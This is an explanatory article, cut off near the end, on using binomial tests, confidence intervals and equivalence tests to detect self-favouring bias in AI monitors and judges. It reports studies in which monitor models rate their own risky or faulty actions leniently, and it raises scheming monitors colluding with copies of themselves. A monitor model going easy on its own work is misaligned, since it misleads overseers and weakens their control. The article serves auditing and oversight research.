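# Detecting bias in AI monitors and evaluators from counts of flagged outcomes

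## What can a count of flags show that a single flag cannot?

AI developers increasingly use one AI system to review the work of another. The reviewer may be a *monitor*, which flags suspicious actions or texts, or a *judge* (some papers write "evaluator"), which scores outputs or picks the better of two. Either can favour one side, such as the side that shares its developer or underlying model. A person reading a single verdict will rarely notice this bias, but is more likely to detect it by counting many verdicts. The statistics are much the same as for checking whether a coin is fair. Most of the difficulty is in working out what count an unbiased reviewer would have produced, and what besides bias could have affected the observed count.

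### Verdicts as data

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files as well as answering questions), contains a monitor of this kind. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the agent's riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. A fast filter first marks each of these actions as block or allow. If the result is block, the classifier reviews the same material again with explicit reasoning, and the second verdict is final. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI uses a system built with its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read each of its internal coding agents' sessions after it ends and pass suspicious cases to people. At both companies, a model reviews work that may come from a closely related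 model or another copy of itself.

An analyst can record a reviewer's verdict as 1 for a *flag* or 0 for no flag, however complex the reviewer is. For a judge that compares two answers, 1 can mean a vote for one answer and 0 a vote for the other. The analyst also records the feature suspected of biasing the verdicts, such as the item's author. Adding up the digits for each author gives a *count*, which omits the order of the verdicts and the particular items they were about.

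Even so crude a summary can be informative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid human testers, each of whom met one plainly dangerous command among routine requests for permission. Only 143 refused it. Any one of the 910 who approved might have misread the line or lost concentration for a moment. But 910 separate lapses of that sort are hard to believe in, and the likelier explanation is that people had stopped reading the requests. (The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact figures call for some caution.)

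### Bias, random error and strictness

Here, *bias* means that a verdict depends on something that should not affect it, such as who wrote the text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes the bias of AI judges similarly, as a tendency to favour certain outputs regardless of their quality, and mentions judges that change their choice when only the order of the answers changes. Human reviewers are biased in this way too. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests, even though a command's position in the session does not affect how dangerous it is.

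Random error, by contrast, affects both authors alike and tends to even out over many items. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same monitor can flag an item on one run and pass it on the next. For this reason, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had each of ten judges score every item three times.

A strict monitor flags a lot of everything, so a high flag rate or a low average score is not a sign of bias until somebody compares it across authors. The fast filter in Claude Code, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check behind it lowers that figure to 0.4%, but in a small set of 52 real cases it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Judges also vary in strictness. In the experiment by Chae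 and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 gave other models' work an average of 6.02 on a seven-point scale, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave 3.50. Mistral gave its own work an average of 5.94, so it was generous to every model, not just itself.

The definition depends heavily on the word "should", and some researchers try to do without it. Harvey Mudd College's *Identifying Bias in Data using Two-Distribution Hypothesis Tests* defines bias as a deviation from a proposed unbiased explanation, for example that a company's hires have the same racial make-up as its applicants. This makes bias calculable, but whoever proposes the unbiased explanation has settled much of the dispute before the calculation starts. If bias is instead defined by the use of irrelevant features, a deviation is only a reason to look for a cause.

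### Why one verdict seldom proves bias

Suppose a monitor flags a harmless code change because it deletes a folder of temporary files. The flag is a mistake, but a careful engineer might have made it too. In ordinary use, no one can tell whether the monitor would have passed the same change if its own model had written it, because each change arrives once, with one author.

In a laboratory, researchers can rerun the same item under different conditions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept an action fixed and presented it either as the model's own earlier output or as material supplied by a user. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a genuine leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral format and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Ratings also shifted in the opposite direction, though five to ten times less often, so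 an observer who saw only one shift could not be sure what it meant. The evidence of bias is the imbalance between the two directions, which has to be measured by counting. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, likewise measure bias in the distribution of a model's answers and accept that they cannot tell whether any particular answer was biased.

Leniency is especially hard to catch case by case, because an investigator can look up each flag the monitor raised and ask for the reasons, but has no record to look up when the monitor fails to raise one.

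Coin tosses show what counting adds. Harvey Mudd College compares two sequences of twenty tosses, one a jumble of heads and tails and the other all heads. A fair coin has the same chance of producing either sequence, one in 1,048,576. Only the all-heads sequence arouses suspicion, because it fits a pattern. A count is about the simplest way to define such a pattern. Of the possible sequences, 125,970 contain twelve heads, as the jumble does, and only one contains twenty.

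### The example: 40 flags against 60

A monitor reviews 1,000 code changes that engineers know to be harmless. The model that the monitor runs on wrote 500 of them, and another model wrote the other 500. The monitor raises 100 flags, as follows.

| Author of the change | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own model | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Another model | 60 | 440 | 500 |
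| Both | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

None of the changes deserved a flag, so every flag is an error. In real traffic, by contrast, it is nearly always possible that one author wrote more harmful code than the other. The *false-flag rate*, the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, is 8% for its own model and 12% for the other. The overall rate of 10% is plausible, since it is close to the 8.5% of Claude Code's fast filter. The difference between the two models could mean that the monitor is lenient towards its own, or it could be due to chance.

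The assumption being tested, called the *null hypothesis*, is that the monitor has no bias. If authorship makes no difference and the two sets of changes are otherwise alike, each flag is equally likely to fall in either set. We would then expect about 50 flags in each set, though rarely exactly 50.

The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the monitor had reviewed only fifty changes from each model, and had flagged four from its own and six from the other. Under the null hypothesis, each flag is like the toss of a fair coin. Ten tosses split at least as unevenly as four to six about three times in four, so the p-value is about 0.75, which gives no reason to suspect bias. Forty to sixty is the same proportion with ten times as many flags. Chance produces a split at least that uneven less often as the number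 of flags grows, and the binomial test calculates how much less often.

### What a p-value is and is not

An auditor who has to act on the result chooses a threshold beforehand, usually 0.05 by convention, and calls a p-value below it significant. The auditor can then make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is a significant result for an unbiased monitor. If the test's assumptions hold, an auditor who always uses a threshold of 0.05 will raise a false alarm for at most 5% of unbiased monitors in the long run. A *missed bias* is a result that is not significant for a biased monitor. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size. Larger biases and larger samples increase power, and a stricter threshold reduces it, so an auditor who wants fewer false alarms from the same data must accept a higher chance of missing a bias.

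A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean a 4% chance that the monitor is unbiased, though people very commonly read it that way. Training does not seem to prevent the mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of this kind in every group, including professional statisticians and teachers of methodology. The American Statistical Association had warned against the mistake in the six principles of its 2016 statement, which the Association for Psychological Science lists.

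Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 monitors, 100 of them biased, with a significance threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%. The test catches 80 of the biased monitors and raises a false alarm for about 45 of the 900 unbiased ones, so 36% of the 125 monitors with a significant result are unbiased. If 500 of the 1,000 had been biased, the same test would have caught 400 and raised 25 false alarms, and the unbiased share would have been about 6%. The share is lower because biased monitors are more common in the second case, and a p-value does not contain that information.

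A large p-value does not show that a monitor is unbiased, either. A biased coin can land heads exactly ten times in twenty. Greenland and colleagues point out that a result which is unsurprising under the null hypothesis may be equally unsurprising under many other hypotheses, and that noise can hide even a large effect in a small study. The monitor with four flags against six might have the same leniency we suspect in the monitor with forty against sixty.

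### Chance, bias and importance

Even a very small p-value for the 40–60 split would show only that chance is a poor explanation. Determining whether the cause is bias, and whether that bias is large enough to matter, requires evidence beyond the count.

A small p-value is not enough to establish bias. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, so a small one does not show which assumption failed. The monitor's verdicts may have influenced one another, or an analyst may have tried twenty comparisons and published the most striking. The two sets of changes may also differ in something other than authorship. All 1,000 are harmless, but some harmless code looks more alarming than other harmless code, and the monitor's own model may run fewer shell commands or leave clearer comments. In that case the monitor could be responding to a feature that it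 should respond to.

Studies of judges have run into this problem. In the blind scoring by Chae and colleagues, the model Kimi K2.6 gave its own work 4.88 on average and other models' work 3.79, a significant difference. But nearly every other judge also put Kimi's work among the best, so quality is the more natural explanation. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when that answer was wrong or worse than its rival's. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a good solution from a bad one, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer even if it has no bias toward its own work. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally poor one and checked whether the judge voted for that less often. Only about half of the earlier results stayed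 significant against this comparison.

Even if the auditor rules all of this out and authorship does change the verdict, the count doesn't show whether the monitor is deliberately protecting its own model or is lenient as a side effect of training. Safety researchers worry about scheming, in which AI systems deliberately work against their overseers, and they would expect a scheming monitor to go easy on copies of itself. However, Khullar and colleagues found such leniency in models that they consider very unlikely to be scheming, and they warn that a pattern resembling collusion may not be decisive evidence of it.

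A statistically significant gap can still be small, because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. In a million reviews, split evenly, false-flag rates of 10.0% and 10.2% would differ significantly, yet the difference would be only one extra flag in every 500 changes. The gap in the example is much larger, at 8% against 12%, which means the monitor's own model gets a third fewer false flags. That does little harm by itself, since a false flag only interrupts someone's work. But the monitor might be equally lenient when its own model writes something dangerous, or even more so. In the coding tests by Khullar and colleagues, models inflated the ratings of their own faulty patches more than those of their correct ones. The auditor cannot tell from the counts of 40 and 60 whether this monitor does the same, because the sample contained no harmful changes. To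 find out, the auditor would have to give the monitor harmful changes from both models and count the flags again.

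## How does the binomial test work, and how many decisions does it need?

The binomial test calculates the p-value of a count. To run it, an auditor needs the count k, the number of decisions n, and the probability p that each decision comes out as 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the example of 40 flags against 60, the decisions are the 100 flags. A flag counts as 1 if it fell on the monitor's own model and as 0 if it fell on the other model, and p is one half because the two models wrote the same number of changes. For a judge that picks the better of two answers, each comparison is a decision. The test assumes that p is the same for every decision and that no decision affects another, so correlated decisions can make its results badly wrong.

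### From a count to a p-value

It helps to start with ten flags. Any particular sequence of ten, such as own, other, other, own and so on, has a probability of one in 1,024. There are 210 sequences with exactly four flags on the monitor's own model, so the probability of a 4–6 split is 210/1,024, or about 21%. For any n, k and p, the binomial formula is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n decisions come out as 1. The other two factors give the probability that those k decisions come out as 1 and the rest as 0.

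With 100 flags, the formula gives a probability of 1.1% for exactly 40 on the monitor's own model. That sounds damning until one works out the probability of exactly 50, which is only 8%. When there are many possible counts, each of them is improbable, including the fairest. The p-value therefore adds up the probabilities of the observed count and of all the more extreme ones. The chance of 40 or fewer is 2.8%, which is the *one-sided* p-value. The *two-sided* p-value also includes the mirror image, 60 or more, and comes to 5.7%. At the usual threshold of 0.05 the result is not significant, though only just. (A test on the full two-by-two table, which also uses the 900 unflagged changes, gives a somewhat smaller p-value.)

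If the monitor had raised 1,000 flags and split them 400 to 600, the two-sided p-value would have been about 3 in 10 billion. This is much smaller than for a 40 to 60 split of 100 flags because the standard deviation of a binomial count, its typical distance from the expected value, grows more slowly than the number of flags. It equals √(np(1 − p)), which is 5 for 100 flags and about 15.8 for 1,000. A count of 40 is therefore two standard deviations below the expected 50, and a count of 400 is more than six below the expected 500.

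An auditor who suspects leniency might prefer the one-sided p-value of 2.8%, which is significant. Using a one-sided test is legitimate if the auditor chose the direction before seeing the counts and would have ignored a monitor that was harsher on its own model. Choosing the side after seeing which way the split leans doubles the rate of false alarms. Khullar and colleagues saw ratings shift in both directions, so a two-sided test seems the better default for AI monitors.

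A two-sided test needs more care when p is not one half, because there is more than one way to calculate its p-value. Suppose the monitor's own model wrote a quarter of the changes, but only one of 20 flags fell on those changes, where five would be expected. The one-sided p-value is 0.024, and doubling it gives 0.049. Many programs instead add up the probabilities of every count that is no more probable than the observed one. Here those counts are zero, one, and ten or more, and the result is 0.038. Both methods are defensible, so the auditor should name one in advance.

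### Why exact tests are cautious

Because counts are whole numbers, only certain p-values are possible. With 100 flags, a 39–61 split has a two-sided p-value of 0.035, and the next possible split, 40–60, has one of 0.057. An auditor who uses a threshold of 0.05 can therefore reject the null hypothesis only when the split is 39–61 or more uneven. This makes the test *conservative*, meaning that it raises a false alarm for fewer unbiased monitors than the threshold allows, in this case 3.5% instead of 5%.

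The gap between the actual false-alarm rate and 5% is larger in small samples. With ten flags, only splits of 1–9 and 0–10 are significant, and the false-alarm rate is 2.1%. With five flags, the test cannot detect bias at the 5% level, because even if the monitor puts all five on the other model, the p-value is 0.0625. The only way to get a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% is to decide borderline counts at random, which few auditors would want to justify to a developer.

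### The normal approximation

Before computers, adding up binomial probabilities was laborious, and statisticians replaced them with the area under a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The calculation needs only the distance between the count and its expected value, in standard deviations:

z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

For 40 flags out of 100, z is −2 and the two-sided p-value is 0.046, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level under the normal approximation but not under the exact test. Most of the error arises because the normal curve is continuous, while counts are whole numbers. If each count is treated as an interval of width one centered on that count, "40 or fewer" ends at 40.5. Using 40.5 in the formula, an adjustment called the continuity correction, gives a p-value of 0.057, almost the exact value.

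The normal approximation to the binomial is poor when flags are rare. A monitor that flags 0.4% of harmless actions, as the two-stage monitor in Claude Code does, will raise an average of two flags in 500 such actions. The matching normal curve puts about 8% of its area below zero, even though the number of flags cannot be negative. Software can compute the exact p-value instantly, so there is little reason to approximate it. The normal curve is still useful for planning sample sizes, and the most common confidence intervals also use it.

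### Reading a confidence interval

A p-value concerns one hypothesis, usually that p is one half. A 95% *confidence interval* contains every value of p that a test at the 5% level would not reject. The 95% describes the method over repeated samples. If many auditors each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. This proportion is called the *coverage*.

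The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of decisions. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed by direct calculation that its coverage, the share of samples whose interval contains the true rate, is often below 95%. With 100 decisions, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but only 91.1% at 10.7%. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% as the sample grows to 591 decisions, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval calculated from one flag just reaches 0.5% with 591 decisions but stops just short with 592, and about 15% of samples contain exactly one flag.

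Textbooks usually advise against the Wald interval unless np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found that this rule does not reliably prevent low coverage. With 40 decisions and a true rate of 50%, both products are 20, but coverage is only 91.9%.

Two better intervals are in common use. The Clopper-Pearson interval comes from the exact test. Its lower end is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which a count that low or lower would. The Wilson interval uses the normal curve, but takes the standard deviation from each rate under test instead of from the observed share, as *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains. Solving for the rates that survive the test gives

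(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± (z√n / (n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The centre of this interval is close to what the auditor would get by adding two 1s and two 0s to the data. The Agresti-Coull interval takes that shortcut literally and then applies the Wald formula.

| Method | 95% interval for 40 flags out of 100 | Contains 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 30.4% to 49.6% | No |
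| Wilson | 30.9% to 49.8% | No |
| Clopper-Pearson | 30.3% to 50.3% | Yes |

Statisticians disagree about which interval to use. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) finds them far too conservative for most rates, especially those near 0 or 1, where most monitors operate. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson for samples of 40 or fewer, along with an interval derived from Bayesian statistics. Wilson's coverage can fall below 95%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the target but fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 decisions. The same paper considers the extra width of Clopper-Pearson a minor drawback and treats the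 choice among the better methods as a matter of preference. That seems right for most purposes, but in a dispute the guaranteed coverage may justify the wider interval. The choice also determines whether the interval includes 50% in the 40–60 example, so an auditor should make it before counting.

Whichever method the auditor picks, the interval is more informative than the verdict "not significant". The data are compatible with the monitor's own model receiving only about 30% of the flags, which would make its false-flag rate less than half of the other model's, but also with practically no difference between the two. For the 400–600 split, the interval runs only from about 37% to 43%. Intervals are just as useful for a single rate. Anthropic reported that 17% of dangerous actions got past Claude Code's two-stage monitor, but that figure came from 52 cases, and nine misses out of 52 would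 have a Wilson interval from about 9% to 30%.

### How many decisions to collect

The auditor can work out the necessary sample beforehand. Suppose the other model's true share of the flags is p₁, which is above one half. If the monitor were unbiased, the observed share would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would call it significant once it was 1.96 of these above one half, at 0.5 + 0.98/√n. In fact the observed share varies around p₁, with a standard deviation of √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n). On a normal curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For a power of 80%, then, the significance threshold has to be at that point:

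p₁ − 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n) = 0.5 + 0.98/√n

Solving for n gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − 0.5)]²

For a true share of 60%, the numerator is 1.39 and the denominator is 0.1, so n is about 194. The exact test is conservative and needs a few more decisions, so 200 is a sensible round figure.

For small biases, the top of the fraction is close to 1.4, so the formula is roughly 2/d², where d is the bias, the distance of the true share from one half. Halving the bias quadruples the required sample because the surplus of flags on one side grows in proportion to n, while the random variation that could hide it grows only with √n. Their ratio is proportional to d√n, so detecting a bias one tenth as large with the same power takes a hundred times as many decisions.

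| True split of the flags | False-flag rates, if 10% overall | Flags needed | Harmless changes to review, at 10% flagged | Harmless changes to review, at 0.4% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 12% and 8% | 200 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 55–45 | 11% and 9% | 780 | 7,800 | 195,000 |
| 51–49 | 10.2% and 9.8% | 19,600 | 196,000 | 4,900,000 |

For a judge, the third column is the number of comparisons, and a laboratory can usually run that many. For a monitor, only the flags provide information about the split, and a good monitor raises few false ones, so auditing it on harmless work takes many decisions. Small biases require a lot of data even when each decision is easy to collect. Researchers who tested real coins for a bias of under one percentage point recorded 350,757 flips.

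The example falls well short of these numbers. If the monitor's true split is 60–40, a test on 100 flags has a power of only 46%, so it will miss the bias more than half the time. With ten flags, the power is about 5%. Small samples also exaggerate the bias in results that reach significance. If the true split is 55–45, a test on 100 flags is significant only when the observed split is 61–39 or more uneven, so any significant result will show a bias at least twice as large as the real one.

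### When the monitor raises no flags

Suppose a monitor reviews 300 of its own model's harmless changes and flags none. Its true false-flag rate could still be near 1%. A monitor with a false-flag rate of p flags nothing in 300 decisions with probability (1 − p)^300. This probability is about 30% for a rate of 0.4%, and it only falls to 5% at a rate of 0.99%. The Wald interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it runs from zero to zero when the observed rate is zero.

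The general bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30. The rule gives a one-sided bound. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 decisions. Under the 3/n rule, an auditor needs 3,000 decisions without a flag to show that a rate is below 0.1%.

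Comparisons are also weak when flags are rare. If the monitor flags three of the other model's 300 changes and none of its own model's 300, that is weak evidence of bias, because three flags would all fall on the same side by chance one time in four. Even if all the flags fall on one side, it takes six to get a p-value below 0.05.

An auditor who wants to estimate a rare rate, rather than just bound it, should also state the acceptable error as a proportion of the rate, as *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends. A margin of one percentage point is precise enough for a rate of 50% but useless for a rate of 0.4%. To estimate a rate of 0.4% to within a quarter of its value, the auditor needs about 61 flags, which means roughly 15,000 harmless actions.

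### Why "not significant" does not mean fair

A developer whose monitor produced the 40–60 split could truthfully report that the test found no significant bias. Yet the split is about 7.5 times more probable if the true share is 40% than if it is 50%. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence. This comparison makes the evidence for bias look as strong as possible, because 40% is the share that fits the data best, but the split is hardly evidence that the monitor is fair.

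Medical researchers have mistaken non-significant results for proof of no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding varices (swollen veins). The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In another case, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks had significant results, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Similarly, a series of small audits could each find no significant bias in a monitor that is biased.

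Some critics want to abandon significance testing because of such mistakes. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues that the inference is at fault, because a rule that treats every non-significant result as proof of no effect would very often miss real effects. In the example, that rule would clear 54% of monitors with a true split of 60–40 when applied to samples of 100 flags.

### Testing for "no bias larger than x"

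An *equivalence test* can show that any bias is smaller than a stated limit. No sample can show that the bias is exactly zero, because the data will always be compatible with a sufficiently small one. The auditor first decides what range of true shares is tolerable, such as 45% to 55%. The usual procedure is then to run two one-sided tests. One takes as its null hypothesis that the true share is 45% or lower, and the other that it is 55% or higher. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the share is between the limits, subject to the usual risk of error. Equivalently, the auditor can check whether a 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside the limits. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at its own end.

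Suppose 480 of 1,000 flags fall on the monitor's own model. The one-sided p-value is about 0.03 against a true share of 45%, and far smaller against 55%. The auditor can therefore claim that the share is within five percentage points of 50%. With 48 of 100 flags, the proportion is the same, but the 90% interval runs from about 40% to 56%, so the auditor can't make that claim.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the four possible outcomes of using an ordinary test and an equivalence test together. With equivalence limits of 45% and 55%, the splits used so far and one much larger sample include an example of each.

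| Own model's flags against the other's | p-value against 50% | 90% Wilson interval for own share | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 | 0.057 | 32% to 48% | Undecided |
| 400–600 | 3 in 10 billion | 37% to 43% | Biased beyond the limit |
| 480–520 | 0.22 | 45.4% to 50.6% | No bias beyond the limit |
| 49,500–50,500 | 0.0016 | 49.2% to 49.8% | Biased, but within the limit |

Equivalence tests need somewhat larger samples than ordinary ones. If the monitor is unbiased and the auditor wants 80% power, adapting Lakens's formula to a single share gives about 860 flags for limits five percentage points either side of one half. An ordinary test needs 780 flags to detect a five-point bias. With limits of one point, the equivalence test needs about 21,400 flags.

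Most of the disagreement will be about where to set the limits. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say there is no universal rule and the choice depends on the consequences of acting on the result. They cite a convention from pharmacology, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of the drug levels they produce in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Applied to the ratio of two false-flag rates, that range would allow the monitor's own model to receive between 44% and 56% of the flags. The range is a convenient starting point, but its use for drugs doesn't justify it for monitors, and a monitor that guards against dangerous actions may need much tighter limits.

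When psychologists have no practical or theoretical basis for a limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their sample has enough power to detect. This would be a bad rule for auditing, because a developer could make its monitor easier to clear by testing it less. With only 100 flags, the limits would be roughly 35% and 65%. The limit should instead depend on the harm that a bias would do, and the auditor should publish it before the count begins.

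The last row of the table shows the opposite danger, that a large sample can make a trivial bias significant. The smallest significant deviation is about 0.98/√n, which is ten percentage points for 100 flags and a tenth of a point for a million. A widely used monitor can produce a million flags, and no two sets of real changes are perfectly matched, so a large enough audit will find a significant difference between almost any two authors. For the 49,500–50,500 split, the useful finding is the interval from 49.2% to 49.8%, which an auditor can compare with the limit.

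## What is lost when only the counts are kept?

To run the binomial test on 100 flags, an auditor needs only one count, such as 40. The test ignores the order of the flags and the items they fell on. A short proof shows when this loses no useful information, but in other cases a fault is visible only in the discarded part of the record.

### Why improbability alone proves nothing

As the two sequences of twenty coin tosses showed, all exact sequences of fair tosses of the same length are equally improbable, so improbability alone is not evidence against chance.

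In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), an English translation of an early nineteenth-century work, Laplace explains why only some improbable outcomes arouse suspicion. People sort the possible outcomes into classes and call an outcome extraordinary if its class is very small. If someone draws the number 475,813 from an urn of a million numbers, nobody is surprised, because nobody had put that number in a class of its own. Drawing the only white ball among a million balls is just as improbable, but it is astonishing because the onlookers had only two classes in mind, white and black. Laplace wrote that regular sequences of heads and tails "occur more rarely only because they are less numerous".

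A count sorts sequences into classes of this kind, one for each possible number of heads.

Belonging to a small class of outcomes is still not enough to make an outcome suspicious. Laplace imagines finding letters on a table in an order that spells "Constantinople". Chance is as likely to produce that order as any other order of the same letters. We suspect that a person arranged them because a person is far more likely than chance to produce that order. If the word existed in no language, we would suspect nothing.

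### The Essex County ballot draws

In New Jersey, county clerks draw lots to decide which party gets the top line of the ballot, a position that politicians believe wins votes. In August 1984 Nicholas Caputo, the clerk of Essex County and a Democrat, put two capsules in a box, shook it, and drew the Democrats' capsule first. Republicans sued. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985), the Democrats had now come first in 40 of the last 41 draws, a figure Caputo had given in a deposition.

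If the draws were fair, 41 of the 2^41 possible sequences contain exactly one Republican win, and one contains none. The chance of a result at least that favourable to the Democrats is therefore 42/2^41, or about 1 in 52 billion. (Neither party had offered a calculation. The court itself suggested "less than one in 50 billion" at the hearing, and the Republicans agreed.)

Caputo's side preferred a count that began in 1968, when the legislature changed the procedure, and left out three years in which deputies had made the draw. The Democrats won all 14 of the remaining draws. The chance of this is 1 in 16,384, which is very small but some three million times larger than the 1 in 52 billion for the longer count. The shorter count covers only draws Caputo made himself, while the longer one covers the county's draws, whoever made them. One judge, who agreed with the result but wanted a stronger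 remedy, wrote that the finger pointed at the system and not at Caputo. David Wildstein, one of the plaintiffs, recalls in *Ballot Draw Day* (2026) that the Democrats also got the top line when Caputo's deputy later took over the drawing.

Metanexus' *Wrongly Inferred Design* objects that the class "at least 40 Democrats" was chosen to fit the result. If the two parties had alternated perfectly for 41 draws, people would have found that strange too, and would have calculated the odds of a different class. The objection has some force, because anyone who would be impressed by enough different patterns will eventually see one. But the Republicans had a reason to care about this class before any draw, since the top line was valuable and the clerk belonged to the other party. And even if a thousand patterns, each as rare as this one, would have led to a lawsuit, the chance of seeing any of them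 would be at most about 1 in 52 million.

In *How Not to Detect Design*, Fitelson, Stephens and Sober base the evidence on a comparison much like Laplace's. The result would be expected if Caputo favoured his party and very surprising if he drew fairly. They also mention an honest clerk who spins a roulette wheel with one pocket labelled "Republican" and all the others "Democrat". On an American wheel, which has 38 pockets, that clerk would have about a 71% chance of putting the Democrats first at least 40 times in 41. The count therefore makes a fair draw very hard to believe, but it doesn't distinguish fraud from a badly designed procedure.

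The court stopped at about the same point. It held that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance", but it found no evidence of fraud and let the draw stand, as the election was over. It urged the clerk to assemble the capsules in full view of the witnesses in future. (Fitelson and colleagues write that the judges decided Caputo had rigged the draws, which the opinion does not bear out.)

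### When order adds nothing

The court's odds did not depend on which of the 41 draws the Republicans won. Ignoring the order of the results is justified if the draws were independent and the Democrats had the same chance in each.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a monitor flags each of n items independently with the same probability p. Any particular sequence of verdicts that contains k flags has the probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), whatever the order. Dividing this by the binomial formula, which covers all the sequences with k flags, gives the probability of one particular sequence when the count is known to be k:

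P(sequence, given k) = p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) / [C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)] = 1 / C(n, k)

The terms with p cancel, so if a monitor flags three items out of five, each of the ten possible arrangements has probability one tenth, whether the monitor's flag rate p is 1% or 99%. An auditor who knows the count learns nothing more about p from the arrangement. If the auditor lost the log and kept only the count, a random shuffle of three 1s and two 0s would be just as informative about p as the original log.

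If the verdicts are independent and each has the same probability p of being a flag, the count of flags is *sufficient* for p, meaning that the arrangement of flags among the verdicts adds no further information about p. The arrangement may still contain a great deal of information about whether those assumptions are true. It is also well suited to testing them, because if they hold, all arrangements with the same count are equally likely and the auditor does not need to know p.

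The argument requires only that the verdicts be *exchangeable*, meaning that every reordering of them has the same probability. This is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose a developer has two versions of a monitor, one that flags 5% of harmless changes and one that flags 15%, and tosses a coin to choose which will review 1,000 harmless changes. For an auditor who does not know which version was chosen, the verdicts are not independent, because each early flag makes the stricter version more likely and so makes later flags more likely. But once the auditor knows the count, the order of the verdicts gives no further evidence about which version is running. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable yes-or-no outcomes always have this structure if the sequence could continue indefinitely, as though someone first picked a probability p at random and then generated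 independent verdicts with it.

Because the outcomes are exchangeable, the auditor can discard their order, but this does not justify using the binomial formula. The two versions have an average flag rate of 10%, so the formula predicts about 100 flags in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The auditor will almost always get about 50 or about 150 instead.

### Same count, different order

Each row below shows twenty verdicts, ten of which are flags. A *run* is an unbroken stretch of identical verdicts, so 0011101 has four runs.

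| Pattern | Verdicts in order | Flags in first ten | Runs | p-value of runs test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 01101000111010010110 | 5 | 13 | 0.48 |
| Alternating | 10101010101010101010 | 5 | 20 | 0.00002 |
| Clustered | 00001111100000111110 | 5 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Drifting | 00010001001101101111 | 2 | 10 | 0.83 |

The binomial test against a rate of one half gives all four rows a p-value of 1. A monitor that can see its earlier verdicts might alternate to keep them balanced. Clusters can form when one suspicious file leads to flags on everything that touches it.

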